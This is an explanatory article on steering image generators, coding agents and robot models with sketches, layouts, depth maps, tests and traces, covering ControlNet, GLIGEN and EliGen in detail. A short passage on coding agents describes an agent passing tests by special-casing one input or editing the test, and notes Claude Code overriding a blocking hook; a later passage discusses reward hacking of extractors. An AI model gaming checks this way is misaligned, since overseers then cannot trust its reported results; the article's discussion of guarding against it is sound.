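# Constraining generative systems with human-made sketches, layouts, tests, specifications and waypoints

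## What a scaffold adds to a written instruction

Generative systems produce pictures, computer code or robot movements in response to a request. Most people make that request in ordinary language, as an *instruction*. A *scaffold* is an object with a definite structure that a person supplies to constrain the output, such as a sketch, a plan of which thing goes where in a picture, a line for a robot arm to follow, or a set of tests that a program has to pass. Engineers sometimes also use "scaffold" for the software that gives a model its tools, files and feedback, but *agent harness* is a clearer name for that. A scaffold usually comes with an instruction, so the question is how much it adds to the instruction.

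### Three short requests

Han and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?*, asked an image generator for a white toy car above a yellow toy car on a wooden table. This request specifies the objects, their colours and their order, but not the cars' sizes, their positions in the frame or whether there is a gap between them. Given requests like this, the generator often put the objects in the right order with hardly any gap. A *layout*, a set of regions in the picture that each belong to one described object, specifies these missing details. In this example, it has a square for the white car, another square below it for the yellow one, and a gap of a fifth of the picture's height between them.

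A programmer's request can be just as short. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a function that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write the version that keeps one copy, and a user who meant the other may not notice. A test that requires the function to return 1, 3, 4 for this input rules out the wrong version. It leaves open a smaller question, whether the output should keep the original order or be sorted, because 1, 3, 4 fits both.

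*MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a robot was told to pick up the bowl when it had a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of it. A line on the camera image from the gripper to the dirty bowl (a *trace*) specifies which bowl the person means and roughly which way the arm should go. The trace has no depth, since it lies flat on the image, and it doesn't specify how hard to grip.

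A longer instruction would also have done much of this. For example, "pick up the dirty bowl" is one word longer than "pick up the bowl" and needs no drawing. The case for scaffolds therefore has to rest on precision, how reliably the system responds, and whether a program can check the result, rather than on the claim that language can't express these things.

### The systems that receive the request

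A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how many recent generators learn a version of this called flow matching. In training, the developers blend a real picture with noise, (1 − t) × noise + t × picture, for random values of t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to picture, which is picture − noise. To generate a picture, the program begins with pure noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted directions to t = 1. The network also receives the written instruction as an input, which steers the result. The starting noise affects the result too, so the same instruction with different noise gives a different picture.

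A coding agent is a language model inside an agent harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the two interact. The harness sends the instruction to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. The main product is usually the code the agent wrote or edited along the way.

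A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers typically train it on recorded demonstrations, each of which pairs images and a sequence of actions with a sentence stating the goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026). Some of these models produce movements much as a language model produces words. Lee and colleagues, for example, divide the range of each component of a movement into 256 steps and have the model predict the step numbers one after another. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes designs that use a single model for everything from those that put a planning model above a controller. Google DeepMind's robots have the second design. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans a task and another that moves the body, and gives as a sample instruction "put the watering can into the green bin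 in the bottom shelf."

### Conditioning and gates

A scaffold can act on such a system before the output exists or after. In *conditioning*, the scaffold goes into the model as an extra input, and the model samples from

p(output | instruction, scaffold).

A scaffold can condition a model's output. ControlNet, for example, is an add-on that feeds edge or depth maps into an image generator, and a trace on a robot's camera image works the same way. Conditioning makes outputs that match the scaffold more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Wu and colleagues note that a generator given one box for a red hat and another for a blue scarf can still make the scarf red.

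A *gate* is an automatic check on a finished output. It accepts the output only if

check(output, scaffold) passes.

A gate ensures that every accepted output passes its check, which conditioning cannot guarantee. But a gate alone does not help the system produce a good output. If the system makes independent attempts from the instruction alone, without feedback, the gate removes the failures and leaves the relative odds of the passing outputs unchanged. An output that passes has probability p(output | instruction) / p(pass | instruction), and every other output has probability zero. If one attempt in fifty passes, the user needs fifty attempts on average to get an acceptable output. Gates also work better for outputs that are easy to discard, such as a function or a picture. A robot cannot undo a movement that has knocked over a glass, so a gate for robots has to check a plan or a simulation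 instead of the finished movement.

How much assurance an accepted output gives depends on the check it passed. Lahiri points out that tests try finitely many inputs, so a function can pass all of them and still fail on another. A formal specification states the required behaviour in a logical language that a program can check, and a proof that the function meets it covers every possible input.

Coding agents mostly work in a third way that combines the two. The agent runs the check itself, reads the result and revises until the check passes. Each new attempt then comes from

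p(output | instruction, scaffold, earlier attempts and their results),

and the same tests that decide when to stop also shape what the agent writes. In Anthropic's *Best practices*, the guide to its coding agent Claude Code, the company recommends this loop, because without a check "looks done" is the only signal available and the user has to find every mistake. The guide also separates written rules from enforced ones. It calls rules in the agent's instruction file "advisory", while a *hook*, a script that runs automatically at a set point in the work, is "deterministic". A user can set a hook to stop the agent from finishing until the tests pass. Even this gate has a limit: after eight blocks in a row, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn.

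The loop makes success more likely, but a pass becomes harder to interpret. If a programmer who hasn't seen the test writes the duplicates function and it returns 1, 3, 4, that is some evidence that the function is right in general. An agent that revises until the test passes could instead add a line for that one input, or change the test if it has permission. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* therefore recommends that, for a bug fix, the user first has the agent write a failing test, saves that test, and only then asks for the repair, with a hook that blocks edits to the test file.

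### Adherence and coverage

*Adherence* is how closely an output matches the scaffold. *Coverage* is how much of the person's intent the scaffold expresses. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like "it did what I asked", but one of Lahiri's examples shows how they differ.

Suppose someone wants a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Their formal specification requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. A function that always returns an empty list adheres perfectly, because an empty list has no elements that could break either condition. The function is still useless, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. Requiring that an element be in the result *exactly when* it is in both lists fixes this gap in coverage. A function that returns only 2 for the lists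 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 then fails on adherence because it omits 3, even though the specification is fully adequate.

Expert reviewers had labelled the faulty version "strong", so people who read a scaffold may not notice that its coverage is low. Lahiri proposes measuring coverage by taking inputs with known correct answers, altering the answers, and counting what share of the altered answers the specification rejects. He calls this property completeness, and for specifications it is close to what coverage means, though the figure depends on which inputs and alterations are chosen. He pairs it with soundness, the requirement that a specification not reject correct behaviour. An unsound scaffold causes a different problem from one with low coverage. If a person draws the line to the wrong bowl, a robot with better adherence will fetch that bowl more reliably.

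An image can follow a layout more or less closely. A common measure of this is intersection over union, which is the area that an object's box shares with its assigned region, divided by the total area the two cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit.

### Changing only the scaffold

An output can match its scaffold even if the scaffold had no effect. For example, a generator given a layout with the white car near the top might have put the car there anyway. The *intervention test* changes only the scaffold, keeping the instruction, the model and the starting noise fixed, and checks whether the output changes to match.

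Han and Zhang ran two tests of this kind on 96 two-object requests. When they moved one region sideways, the corresponding object moved about 91% as far on average. They also swapped the two regions, so that the description of the white car now applied to the region where the yellow car had been. The average overlap between each object and its own original region fell from 0.866 to 0.020 because the objects had changed places. When either object could count for either region, the overlap stayed at 0.881 because the same two areas were still full. An evaluator who checked only which areas were occupied would have missed the swap.

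The layout therefore controlled the picture, but in another experiment by Han and Zhang, this kind of control usually didn't give better results than text alone. They trained 18 pairs of small generators on simple coloured shapes. In each pair, one generator worked from a predicted plan of the scene and the other worked directly from text. All 18 plan-based generators placed objects better when the researchers corrected their plans, so all of them used the plan. With uncorrected plans, only four beat their text-only counterparts.

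The test also works for code. It would involve changing the expected answer for the duplicates function from 1, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and checking whether the function changes too. A coding agent can take a different approach on each run, so a single comparison would prove little and each version would need many runs.

### Where the scaffold comes from

Strictly speaking, a scaffold is made by a person, but much of the research uses substitutes because handmade sketches and traces are slow to collect in the numbers needed for training.

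Some substitutes come from existing data. Lee and colleagues made training traces by having a vision model mark the robot's gripper in every frame of recorded demonstrations, then connecting at most five of those points into a line. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *RT-Sketch*, built a robot controller that takes a hand-drawn sketch of the desired scene, but trained it on synthetic sketches. Other substitutes are predictions. *SpatialGuard* (2026) describes a model that converts the user's words into positions, depth order, orientations and camera settings before another component renders the picture. TiCoder, a tool that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, is a mixed case because a model proposes tests and the programmer approves or rejects them.

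Success with scaffolds extracted from finished pictures or completed movements probably overstates, by an unknown amount, how well the same system would handle scaffolds drawn by people. An extracted scaffold describes something already shown to be possible, and usually describes it accurately. A person's sketch may have the wrong proportions, and a path they draw for a movement may pass through an object such as a cup.

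A scaffold that a model predicts from the text adds no information about the user's wishes. If a model draws two boxes from "a white car above a yellow car" and they help, this shows that an intermediate plan is useful to the system, but not what the user could have added. Predicted plans can also be poor. On 192 requests, Han and Zhang's generator produced the right objects in the right order with a visible gap 166 times from text alone, 169 times with boxes from a language model, and 190 times with boxes from a fixed rule that always placed two equal squares well apart. The fixed rule is the closest of these to a careful human layout because the researchers chose the spacing, but nobody drew the boxes for a particular picture, and they are tidier than most people's would be.

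### The case against language, and for it

Lee and colleagues give three reasons not to steer a robot by words alone. A model needs a great many examples of language paired with action before it links the two reliably. Language is vague about sizes, distances and end points. And models trained further for particular tasks tend to work with only a narrow range of phrasings. Only the vagueness is inherent in language. The other two problems come from current training, and better models could remove them. They still matter, though, since in the trial with the two bowls a drawn trace succeeded 75% of the time, 33 percentage points more than instructions in the participants' own words.

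Fakhoury and colleagues make the standard complaint about written instructions for code, that nothing can mechanically compare a program with a sentence. This holds for tests and proofs, which need something exact to check against, but it matters somewhat less now that a second model can read the instruction and the result together. Anthropic suggests this as one way to verify an agent's work, with a fresh model that tries to refute the result. This reviewer can be wrong, and Anthropic warns that a model prompted to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

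Language, however, is quick to use, and everyone already has it. Google DeepMind's page for its current robot models, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises that users can redirect a robot without technical language. Scaffolds take more effort, and Fakhoury and colleagues cite earlier research in which users struggled to write enough tests by hand to tell the candidate programs apart. That effort is often unnecessary. Sundaresan and colleagues found that their sketch-driven robot did about as well as a language-driven one in straightforward settings, and did better when the language was ambiguous or distracting objects were in view.

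A better-written instruction can also provide some of a scaffold's benefit. On a new set of 288 requests, Han and Zhang's generator left the required gap in 126 pictures when given only the original wording. Adding one sentence that asked for a gap of at least 5% of the picture's width or height raised the number to 233. A well-spaced layout with the original wording reached 276, so the added sentence produced about 70% of the layout's improvement. This was one generator and one simple kind of picture, but in any study that compares a careful scaffold with a careless instruction, a better instruction might have produced some of the same gain.

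Some parts of an instruction cannot be drawn at all. "Take the dirty bowl, unless someone is still eating from it" contains an exception that no line on a camera image can express. Similarly, a test can record the right answer for a particular input, but not the reason it is right. If the user wants the duplicates gone because each number stands for a customer who must not get two letters, a programmer would need to know that to handle an input nobody had thought to test.

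## Sketches, edge maps and depth maps in image generators

A user can control the composition of a generated picture by supplying another picture, such as a line drawing of the scene or a depth map, in which the brightness of each pixel represents its distance from the camera. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) presented ControlNet, the add-on from which most methods for this derive. Drawn input has since become an ordinary consumer feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced Sketch, a tool that lets ChatGPT users draw what they want.

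### What each kind of map fixes

An edge map contains the outlines in a picture. The Canny method draws a thin line wherever brightness changes sharply, so its maps also include folds in clothing, lettering and the borders of shadows. HED, a neural network, produces softer lines. Both kinds fix where the outlines go and leave colour, material and lighting free. A depth map fixes the shapes and distances of things but omits surface detail that has no depth, such as a poster on a wall. A segmentation map assigns each pixel a category, such as wall, sky or person, but doesn't fix what each area looks like inside its borders.

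Programs can extract edge maps and depth maps from a photograph. A sketch has only the lines that somebody chose to draw. It constrains the generated image less than an edge map does, and it does not show which of its lines are accurate.

Some maps also constrain a generator more than others. *Uni-ControlNet* (2023) describes a generator that accepts several maps at once and reports tests with contradictory pairs. In the sample pictures, the HED map had the most influence, followed by Canny edges, sketches and depth, while a stick-figure pose had little effect. When the generator received an HED outline of one dog and a sketch of another, it left out the sketched dog's head, even though the HED outline did not conflict with that part of the sketch.

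### How ControlNet works

Zhang and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on billions of pictures. Pictures paired with maps are much scarcer, and for many kinds of map the largest collections held about 100,000 pairs. Training the whole generator further on so few examples could erase much of what it had learned. ControlNet avoids this by leaving the generator unchanged and training a second network beside it.

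In Stable Diffusion, an encoder condenses the noisy picture into increasingly abstract features, which pass through a middle block to a decoder that predicts the noise to remove. Zhang and colleagues freeze all three parts and train a copy of the encoder's 12 blocks and the middle block. A small extra network shrinks the map from 512 × 512 pixels to the 64 × 64 grid that Stable Diffusion works on. The copy receives the map together with the noisy picture, and the program adds the copy's output to the signals that enter the frozen decoder.

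For a single block, let x be the incoming features and c the map. The frozen block F, with weights Θ, would output F(x; Θ). With ControlNet the output is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ′ ) ).

Θ′ denotes the copy's weights, which start out equal to Θ. Z₁ and Z₂ are *zero convolutions*, layers that multiply the features at each position by a set of weights and add a constant. These weights and constants all start at zero, so before training Z₂ outputs zero for any input, and y = F(x; Θ), which is what the original generator would have produced.

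A layer whose weights start at zero can still learn. For a single number h, the layer computes Z₂(h) = w × h + b, where w and b start at zero. The output changes with w at a rate of h, which is generally not zero, so the first training step can change w. The output changes with h at a rate of w, which is still zero, so that step leaves the copy and Z₁ unchanged. They start to learn once w has changed. Randomly initialised layers would add noise to a working generator from the start and send random corrections back into the copy. When Zhang and colleagues tried such layers, the results fell to about the level of a much lighter version with a single layer in place of each copied block.

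The network is trained, as usual, to predict the noise in a noisy picture, but with that picture's map as an extra input. Zhang and colleagues replaced the text prompt with an empty one for half of the examples, so that the network had to learn to recognise objects from the map. The network began to follow the map abruptly, usually within 10,000 training steps and in one run at step 6,133. Before then, its pictures looked good but had little to do with the map.

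Training a ControlNet also took relatively little data and computing power. Zhang and colleagues trained one for depth maps in five days on a single consumer graphics card, using 200,000 examples. They then asked 12 people to tell its pictures from those of a depth-guided version of Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on a large computing cluster with more than 12 million images. Even after practising on examples from both, the participants were right only about 52% of the time.

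### Measuring adherence

To measure adherence, researchers run an extractor on the generated picture and compare the resulting map with the input map, using a metric suited to the type of map. *ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used mean intersection over union (mIoU) across all categories for segmentation maps and root-mean-square error (RMSE) for depth maps. For Canny edges it used the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra edge pixels, and for softer edges a measure of local similarity.

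Suppose a depth map has four pixels on a scale from 0 (far) to 255 (near), and the user asks for 200, 200, 120 and 40. The extractor reads the generated picture as 190, 210, 110 and 90. The errors are 10, 10, 10 and 50, so

RMSE = √((10² + 10² + 10² + 50²) / 4) = √700 ≈ 26.5.

The average error is only 20. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the fourth pixel, perhaps a piece of background that came out much too close, contributes 2,500 of the 2,800 in the sum.

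Now suppose a different extractor reads the fourth pixel of the same picture as 60. That pixel's error is then 20, and the score halves to √175 ≈ 13.2 although the picture hasn't changed.

Testing the extractor on real photographs shows roughly how large its own errors are. Li and colleagues ran a segmentation model on photographs for which people had labelled the correct map, and it scored an mIoU of 50.7 out of 100. On pictures that ControlNet had generated from such maps, it scored 32.55. About 18 points of the 67-point shortfall from a perfect score are therefore attributable to ControlNet. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with another segmentation model, which scored 0.35 on generated pictures and 0.58 on real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

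### Training a generator on its adherence score

Li and colleagues turned this measurement into a training signal. Their *consistency loss* is the difference between the input map c and the map D(x′) that an extractor D reads from the generated picture x′:

total loss = ordinary denoising loss + λ × difference(c, D(x′)).

Generating each picture in 50 steps and tracing the error back through all of them would take about 340 gigabytes of memory per example. ControlNet++ instead adds a little noise to a real training picture, has the network remove it in a single step, and applies the extractor to the result. This works only when there is little noise, so the loss covers just the lowest 200 of the 1,000 noise levels. This method raised mIoU from 32.55 to 43.64, about 60% of the way to the score for real photographs.

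A generator trained on an extractor's readings could learn to produce pictures that score well only because the extractor misreads them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. For segmentation and depth, Li and colleagues guarded against it by training with a weaker extractor and testing with a stronger one. For edges they used the same extractor for both, which makes those gains harder to trust. The choice of extractor mattered. Training with the weakest of three segmentation models gave a final score of 31.96, slightly lower than training with no consistency loss.

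ControlNet++ also reports a better test of its segmentation result, which trains new segmentation models from scratch on generated pictures, with the original human labels as the correct answers, and evaluates them on the dataset's own validation images. The model trained on ControlNet++ pictures scored 1.19 points higher than the one trained on ControlNet pictures. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on an extractor's output for the generated pictures.

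Konovalova, Idrisov and colleagues (2025), in *Heeding the Inner Voice*, extended the feedback to earlier steps. A generator settles most of the composition while the picture is still very noisy, so feedback on the last 200 noise levels comes late. Applying the consistency loss to 920 levels cut the depth error from 34.0 to 25.7, but it also added stray lines and ragged edges to the pictures. Their FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, worsened from 18.6 to 22.4. This happened because a one-step guess from a very noisy picture is blurry, and a depth extractor can't estimate depth properly from a blurry picture.

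The generator's internal features already contain the spatial structure at that stage. Konovalova and colleagues therefore trained a small network, a *probe*, to read the map directly from these features. They used the probe only while training ControlNet, penalising any difference between its output and the input map, and kept the consistency loss for the later steps.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the depth error from 27.6 with the consistency loss alone to 26.1. The error fell by similar or smaller amounts on newer generators, from 30.2 to 28.3 on SDXL, from 31.1 to 30.3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 29.2 to 27.9 on FLUX.1. For segmentation, the method reached an mIoU of 40.2, against 38.1 for ControlNet++ when Konovalova and colleagues retrained it. Both scores are below the 43.64 that Li and colleagues reported, perhaps because the retraining was shorter.

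All of these depth scores come from DPT-Large, an extractor from the same family as the one used during training. For FLUX.1, Konovalova and colleagues also scored the same pictures with Depth Anything V2, which was not used in training.

| Training of ControlNet for FLUX.1 | Depth error, DPT-Large | Depth error, Depth Anything V2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.1 | 33.9 | 16.0 |
| Consistency loss only | 29.2 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
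| Probe only | 32.1 | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| Both | 27.9 | 31.5 | 22.5 |

The best method depends on the extractor. Under Depth Anything V2, the gain from the consistency loss shrinks from 3.9 to 1.5, which suggests that more than half of it was specific to the DPT family. The gain from the probe alone grows from 1.0 to 5.0. This is odd because the probe also learned from DPT depth maps, and nothing in the results explains it. Still, the probe alone has the lowest error under the independent extractor and the lowest FID. On these figures it looks like the better choice for FLUX.1, although Konovalova and colleagues propose the combination.

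Some newer generators accept pictures as part of a request, without an add-on. Konovalova and colleagues gave the same depth maps to two of them, FLUX.2 klein and UniPic2, and measured errors of 46.1 and 65.0, against 27.9 for their own specialised system. The comparison isn't quite fair, because developers trained these two models mainly for editing, where the input picture supplies content and appearance instead of exact geometry. In comparisons with klein, participants judged that the specialised system followed the depth map better 72.6% of the time, but they preferred its looks only 31.1% of the time.

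### When the map is drawn by hand

Li and colleagues left sketches out of their training method because they had no suitable sketch extractor. A good extractor wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the right picture for a clumsy sketch often departs from the sketch.

In a typical case from *ProgressNet*, Basu, Utintu and Song (2026) gave FLUX.1 with a ControlNet a rough sketch and the instruction "sheep standing in a field". The generator followed the lines so closely that it produced an unrealistic animal, although the drawer presumably wanted a normal sheep and couldn't draw one. A score that extracts lines from the output and compares them with the sketch would rank this picture above one with better anatomy.

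*SketchSense* (2026) points out that an odd shape in a sketch may be a mistake or intentional, so correcting every one would also be wrong. For example, the drawing alone doesn't show whether a sheep's very long neck is a mistake or a joke. The SketchSense system estimates how reliable each part of the sketch is, and the user can also mark how it should treat particular areas.

*SketchFlex* (2025) describes a tool that lets the user decide how to correct a rough sketch. For each roughly drawn object, it generates several candidates and shows the four that best fit the drawing and the description. The user picks one and can move or resize it. The tool then extracts Canny edges from the chosen objects, producing an edge map as clean as one from a photograph, and feeds the map to a ControlNet.

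Evaluations of sketch input need to measure both photorealism and closeness to the sketch. In *SketchingReality* (2026), 23 participants compared pairs of pictures generated from freehand sketches. For each pair, they chose the more photorealistic picture, the one closer to the sketch, and the one that better balanced these qualities.

### Control strength and contradictory requests

A user who doubts their own drawing can turn down the control strength, a number λ that scales ControlNet's contribution:

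new features = original features + λ × ControlNet's addition.

At λ = 0 the map has no effect. A low setting lets the generator depart from the bad parts of a sketch, but equally from the good parts. A high setting can spoil the picture. Zhang and colleagues had 12 people rank the results of five methods on hand-drawn sketches, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one older method shown at two strengths. Doubling that method's strength from 1.6 to 3.2 raised its average rank for fidelity from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its average rank for quality from 3.21 to 2.52. ControlNet did better on both, with 4.28 and 4.22. Turning ControlNet up further does not reliably improve adherence, though. In examples from Li and colleagues, higher settings did not produce a closer match and sometimes distorted the picture severely.

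The balance also matters when the map and the instruction disagree, as when someone supplies the depth map of a horse and asks for a cow. Zhang and colleagues tested conflicting instructions and judged that ControlNet handled them adequately, but Li and colleagues later found that it often struggled to generate accurate content when the instruction was empty or contradicted the map. According to *SemanticControl* (2025), such models tend to favour the map, so the picture fails to show what the text describes. In this example, the result would be a horse with a cow's colouring.

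*SmartControl* (2024) replaces the single strength setting with a predicted value for each area, based on how strongly the map and text conflict there. If the prompt asks for a cow but the depth map shows a horse, the map could still determine where the cow stands while the cow's head and neck take a different shape. *ControlNet++* instead follows the map more strictly, even when the text contradicts it. SmartControl is a sensible default for someone who picked the map because it was roughly right, and ControlNet++ suits someone who prepared the map with care, but neither method detects which case applies.

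### Unfinished drawings

Most of this research assumes a finished sketch, but people draw a few strokes, look at the result and change something. Basu and colleagues tested generators on partial sketches, using 10,000 freehand scene drawings with recorded stroke order. FLUX.1 with a ControlNet produced less realistic images from the complete sketch (FID 67.9) than from a tenth of it (FID 32.9).

The likely cause is inaccurate lines rather than the number of lines. For freehand drawings of single objects, which are easier to draw accurately than whole scenes, the FID rose only from 104.7 to 115.5. For contour drawings that match the edges in a photograph, a combined score for realism and consistency between stages stayed level as the drawing filled in (0.735 early and 0.749 late). The same score fell by almost half for the freehand scenes, from 1.836 to 0.999. Results from extracted or traced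 maps are therefore weak evidence of how a generator will handle an ordinary user's complicated drawing.

ProgressNet, a system by Basu and colleagues, uses its previous picture to guide the next one. When the user adds strokes, ProgressNet feeds that picture back into the ControlNet along with the new sketch. When the user erases strokes, it first paints the affected area of the previous picture white. When the user changes the instruction, it greys out the areas that the sketch doesn't yet determine. It also reuses some internal features from the previous turn and adjusts how strongly the previous picture influences the new one. None of this requires training, and each turn takes about 0.83 seconds.

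On the freehand scenes, ProgressNet's FID changed little, from 36.5 with a tenth of the sketch drawn to 37.3 with the complete sketch. It was slightly worse than the plain ControlNet's at the start and much better later. Nearly all of the improvement came from the remembered picture, which alone lowered the FID for complete sketches from 67.9 to 36.6.

These scores reflect how realistic the pictures are and how well they match the caption and the photograph behind each drawing. None of them measures how closely the picture's outlines follow the strokes. Part of ProgressNet's advantage may come from following bad lines less closely, which could well be what users want. Participants in the user studies preferred it to five competitors on every reported criterion. The gap was largest for erasing strokes, where ProgressNet received 85.2% of the normalised score and the runner-up received 6.7%.

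Erasing strokes also tests whether the picture depends only on the current sketch. Basu and colleagues took 100 drawings from 50% to 70% complete, then removed the new strokes so that the last sketch was identical to the first. The pictures returned about 30% of the way to their earlier state when the program cleared its stored features on erasure, and about 2% when it kept them. ProgressNet can produce different pictures from the same sketch, depending on what the user drew and erased before, because the memory that keeps a scene stable also preserves some of what the user wanted to remove.

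Basu and colleagues also compare ProgressNet with Nano Banana Pro, Google DeepMind's commercial image model. They entered the same sketches and text in Nano Banana Pro's public chat interface and asked it to follow the drawing. In the pictures they show, ProgressNet appears to keep closer to the sketch. The comparison includes no scores, and they say it does not establish a ranking.

### Sketching compared with prompting

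The SketchFlex study asked 12 participants, most of them new to image generators, to reproduce reference pictures using first text alone, then roughly drawn regions that each had a description, and finally SketchFlex. The average overlap between their objects and those in the reference was 0.314 with text, 0.418 with described regions and 0.535 with SketchFlex. Their ratings of how well the results matched their intentions rose in the same order, from 3.16 to 4.08 to 6.16 out of 7.

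The study's design favours the sketching tools in two ways. Everyone used the three tools in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Reproducing a given picture also depends mostly on positioning things correctly, which is what drawing helps with most. In the more complex of the two tasks, the difference between rough regions and refined sketches (0.396 against 0.456) could be due to chance.

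Drawing also helped in interface design, though the effect was smaller. Participants in the *ControlGUI* (2025) study rated their control at 4.00 out of 7 when they could add a wireframe, a simple plan of where the buttons and text go, to the written instruction, and at 2.58 with the instruction alone.

In both of these studies people drew and wrote. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) reports a study that also tested drawing without words. Participants developed product ideas with text, with sketches, or with sketches plus tags, and found it harder to express the direction and scope of an idea by sketching alone than by writing. This makes sense for early design work, where a request such as "a chair for people who hate sitting" can be useful but impossible to draw.

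## Layouts that assign objects to regions of a picture

A layout names each object in a picture and gives it a region, usually a rectangle, but leaves the object's shape, angle and details to the generator. An edge map or a depth map instead fixes the shapes without naming them. A text-to-image generator normally applies the whole instruction everywhere in the picture, so to follow a layout, the system has to limit the effect of each object's phrase to that object's region.

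### Tying a phrase to a region

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GLIGEN*, added boxes to an existing diffusion generator. Like ControlNet, GLIGEN leaves the original weights frozen and trains new layers. For each box, a small neural network (an MLP) combines the phrase and the box's corner coordinates into one list of numbers, a *grounding token*:

token = MLP(text features of the phrase, encoded coordinates of the box).

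The generator already has two kinds of attention layer. In one, each patch of the picture draws information from the other patches. In the next, it draws information from the words of the instruction. GLIGEN inserts a new layer between them, in which the patches also draw information from the grounding tokens:

new v = v + β × tanh(γ) × SelfAttention([v, tokens]).

Here v stands for the features of the patches, and the program keeps only the patches' share of the attention output. The learned number γ starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layer has no effect at first, which protects the working generator much as ControlNet's zero convolutions do. The network is still trained only to predict the noise in a noisy picture. Correct placement isn't rewarded directly, but knowing where each object is makes the noise easier to predict.

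The number β is a switch used during generation. If it is set to 1 for the first fifth of the steps and to 0 afterwards, the boxes determine the composition and the original generator fills in the details, which can improve the picture's quality.

On COCO, a standard set of photographs with labelled boxes, a detector compared the objects in generated pictures with the requested boxes. GLIGEN scored 21.7 for average precision, where 100 is a perfect match, and a text-only generator trained on the same photographs' captions scored 0.6. The difference is little evidence of how layouts compare with language, because the text-only generator was given only the captions, not the boxes. Li, Liu and colleagues report its score for reference only.

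GLIGEN's box layer passes its output to the layer that processes the instruction. As a side effect, details from the instruction can be missing from the picture, a problem *ReGround* (2024) calls "description omission".

Coordinate tokens remain in use. Kim, Park and Cho (2026), in *High-Resolution Artwork Outpainting with Global Blueprint Guidance and Layout Control*, use them, again with a gate that starts at zero, to place new objects when extending a painting beyond its edges. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *EliGen*, took a different approach and gave the generator no coordinates at all. Their generator, FLUX.1, processes words and picture patches in a single attention layer. EliGen adds a mask M that controls which pairs of items can exchange information:

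attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + log M) V.

The term QKᵀ / √d measures how relevant each item is to each other item, and V contains the information passed between them. Where M is 1, log M is 0 and the score doesn't change. Where M is 0, log M is minus infinity, so the softmax gives that pair a weight of zero.

When EliGen draws two toy cars, the phrase "white toy car" exchanges information only with the image patches in its assigned region. It exchanges none with the phrase "yellow toy car", which helps stop the colours from mixing. All the patches exchange information with one another so that the picture stays coherent. EliGen treats the overall instruction as another phrase, whose region is the whole picture.

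The mask alone is not enough to put each object in its region. Zhang, Duan and colleagues show this with a picture of a desk with a laptop, a pot of roses and a book. Before training, the masks changed how the roses looked but didn't move the laptop or the book into their regions. This is probably because a mask limits where a phrase can act, but the generator has not yet been trained to put the object there, and the overall instruction still acts everywhere. The researchers then trained the system on about 500,000 pictures that FLUX.1 had generated and a vision-language model had labelled with rectangles. The trained system also handled regions of other shapes.

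On COCO, objects generated by EliGen had 73.9% overlap with their boxes, slightly less than InstanceDiffusion (76.2%), a system that takes coordinates, but much more than GLIGEN (59.5%). Yet people rated EliGen's spatial accuracy higher, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.45 for InstanceDiffusion. Zhang, Duan and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to EliGen's soft regions, which can let an object extend past its box to make the picture coherent. This lowers the overlap score, but a user who drew the box roughly may not mind.

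### Comparing layouts with a capable text-only generator

Han and Zhang tested text more fairly. They used Qwen-Image, a recent generator, with an adapter called EliGen-V2, which supplies the extra weights for regional attention. Each request specified two objects, their colours, a background and a direction, such as one object above the other. They counted a picture as a success if it showed exactly the right objects, fully visible, with their centres in the right order and a gap of at least 5% of the picture's width or height between them.

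On 96 requests, the original generator succeeded 69 times, and generation with boxes from a language model succeeded 89 times. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the boxes, because using them also required the adapter. On 192 new requests, Han and Zhang therefore also tested the adapter with text alone and the fixed rule that always supplies two well-separated squares.

| Input | Right objects in the right order | Also no overlap | Also a gap of at least 5% |
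|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, text only | 187 | 181 | 152 |
| Adapter, text only | 186 | 184 | 166 |
| Adapter, predicted layout | 172 | 172 | 169 |
| Adapter, fixed rule | 190 | 190 | 190 |

Loading the adapter without any regions raised successes from 152 to 166. The fixed rule added another 24, but only four came from getting the objects and their order right, and the other 20 came from spacing. With text alone, the generator rarely put an object on the wrong side, so the usual argument for layouts, that generators confuse left and right, hardly applies to simple requests like these.

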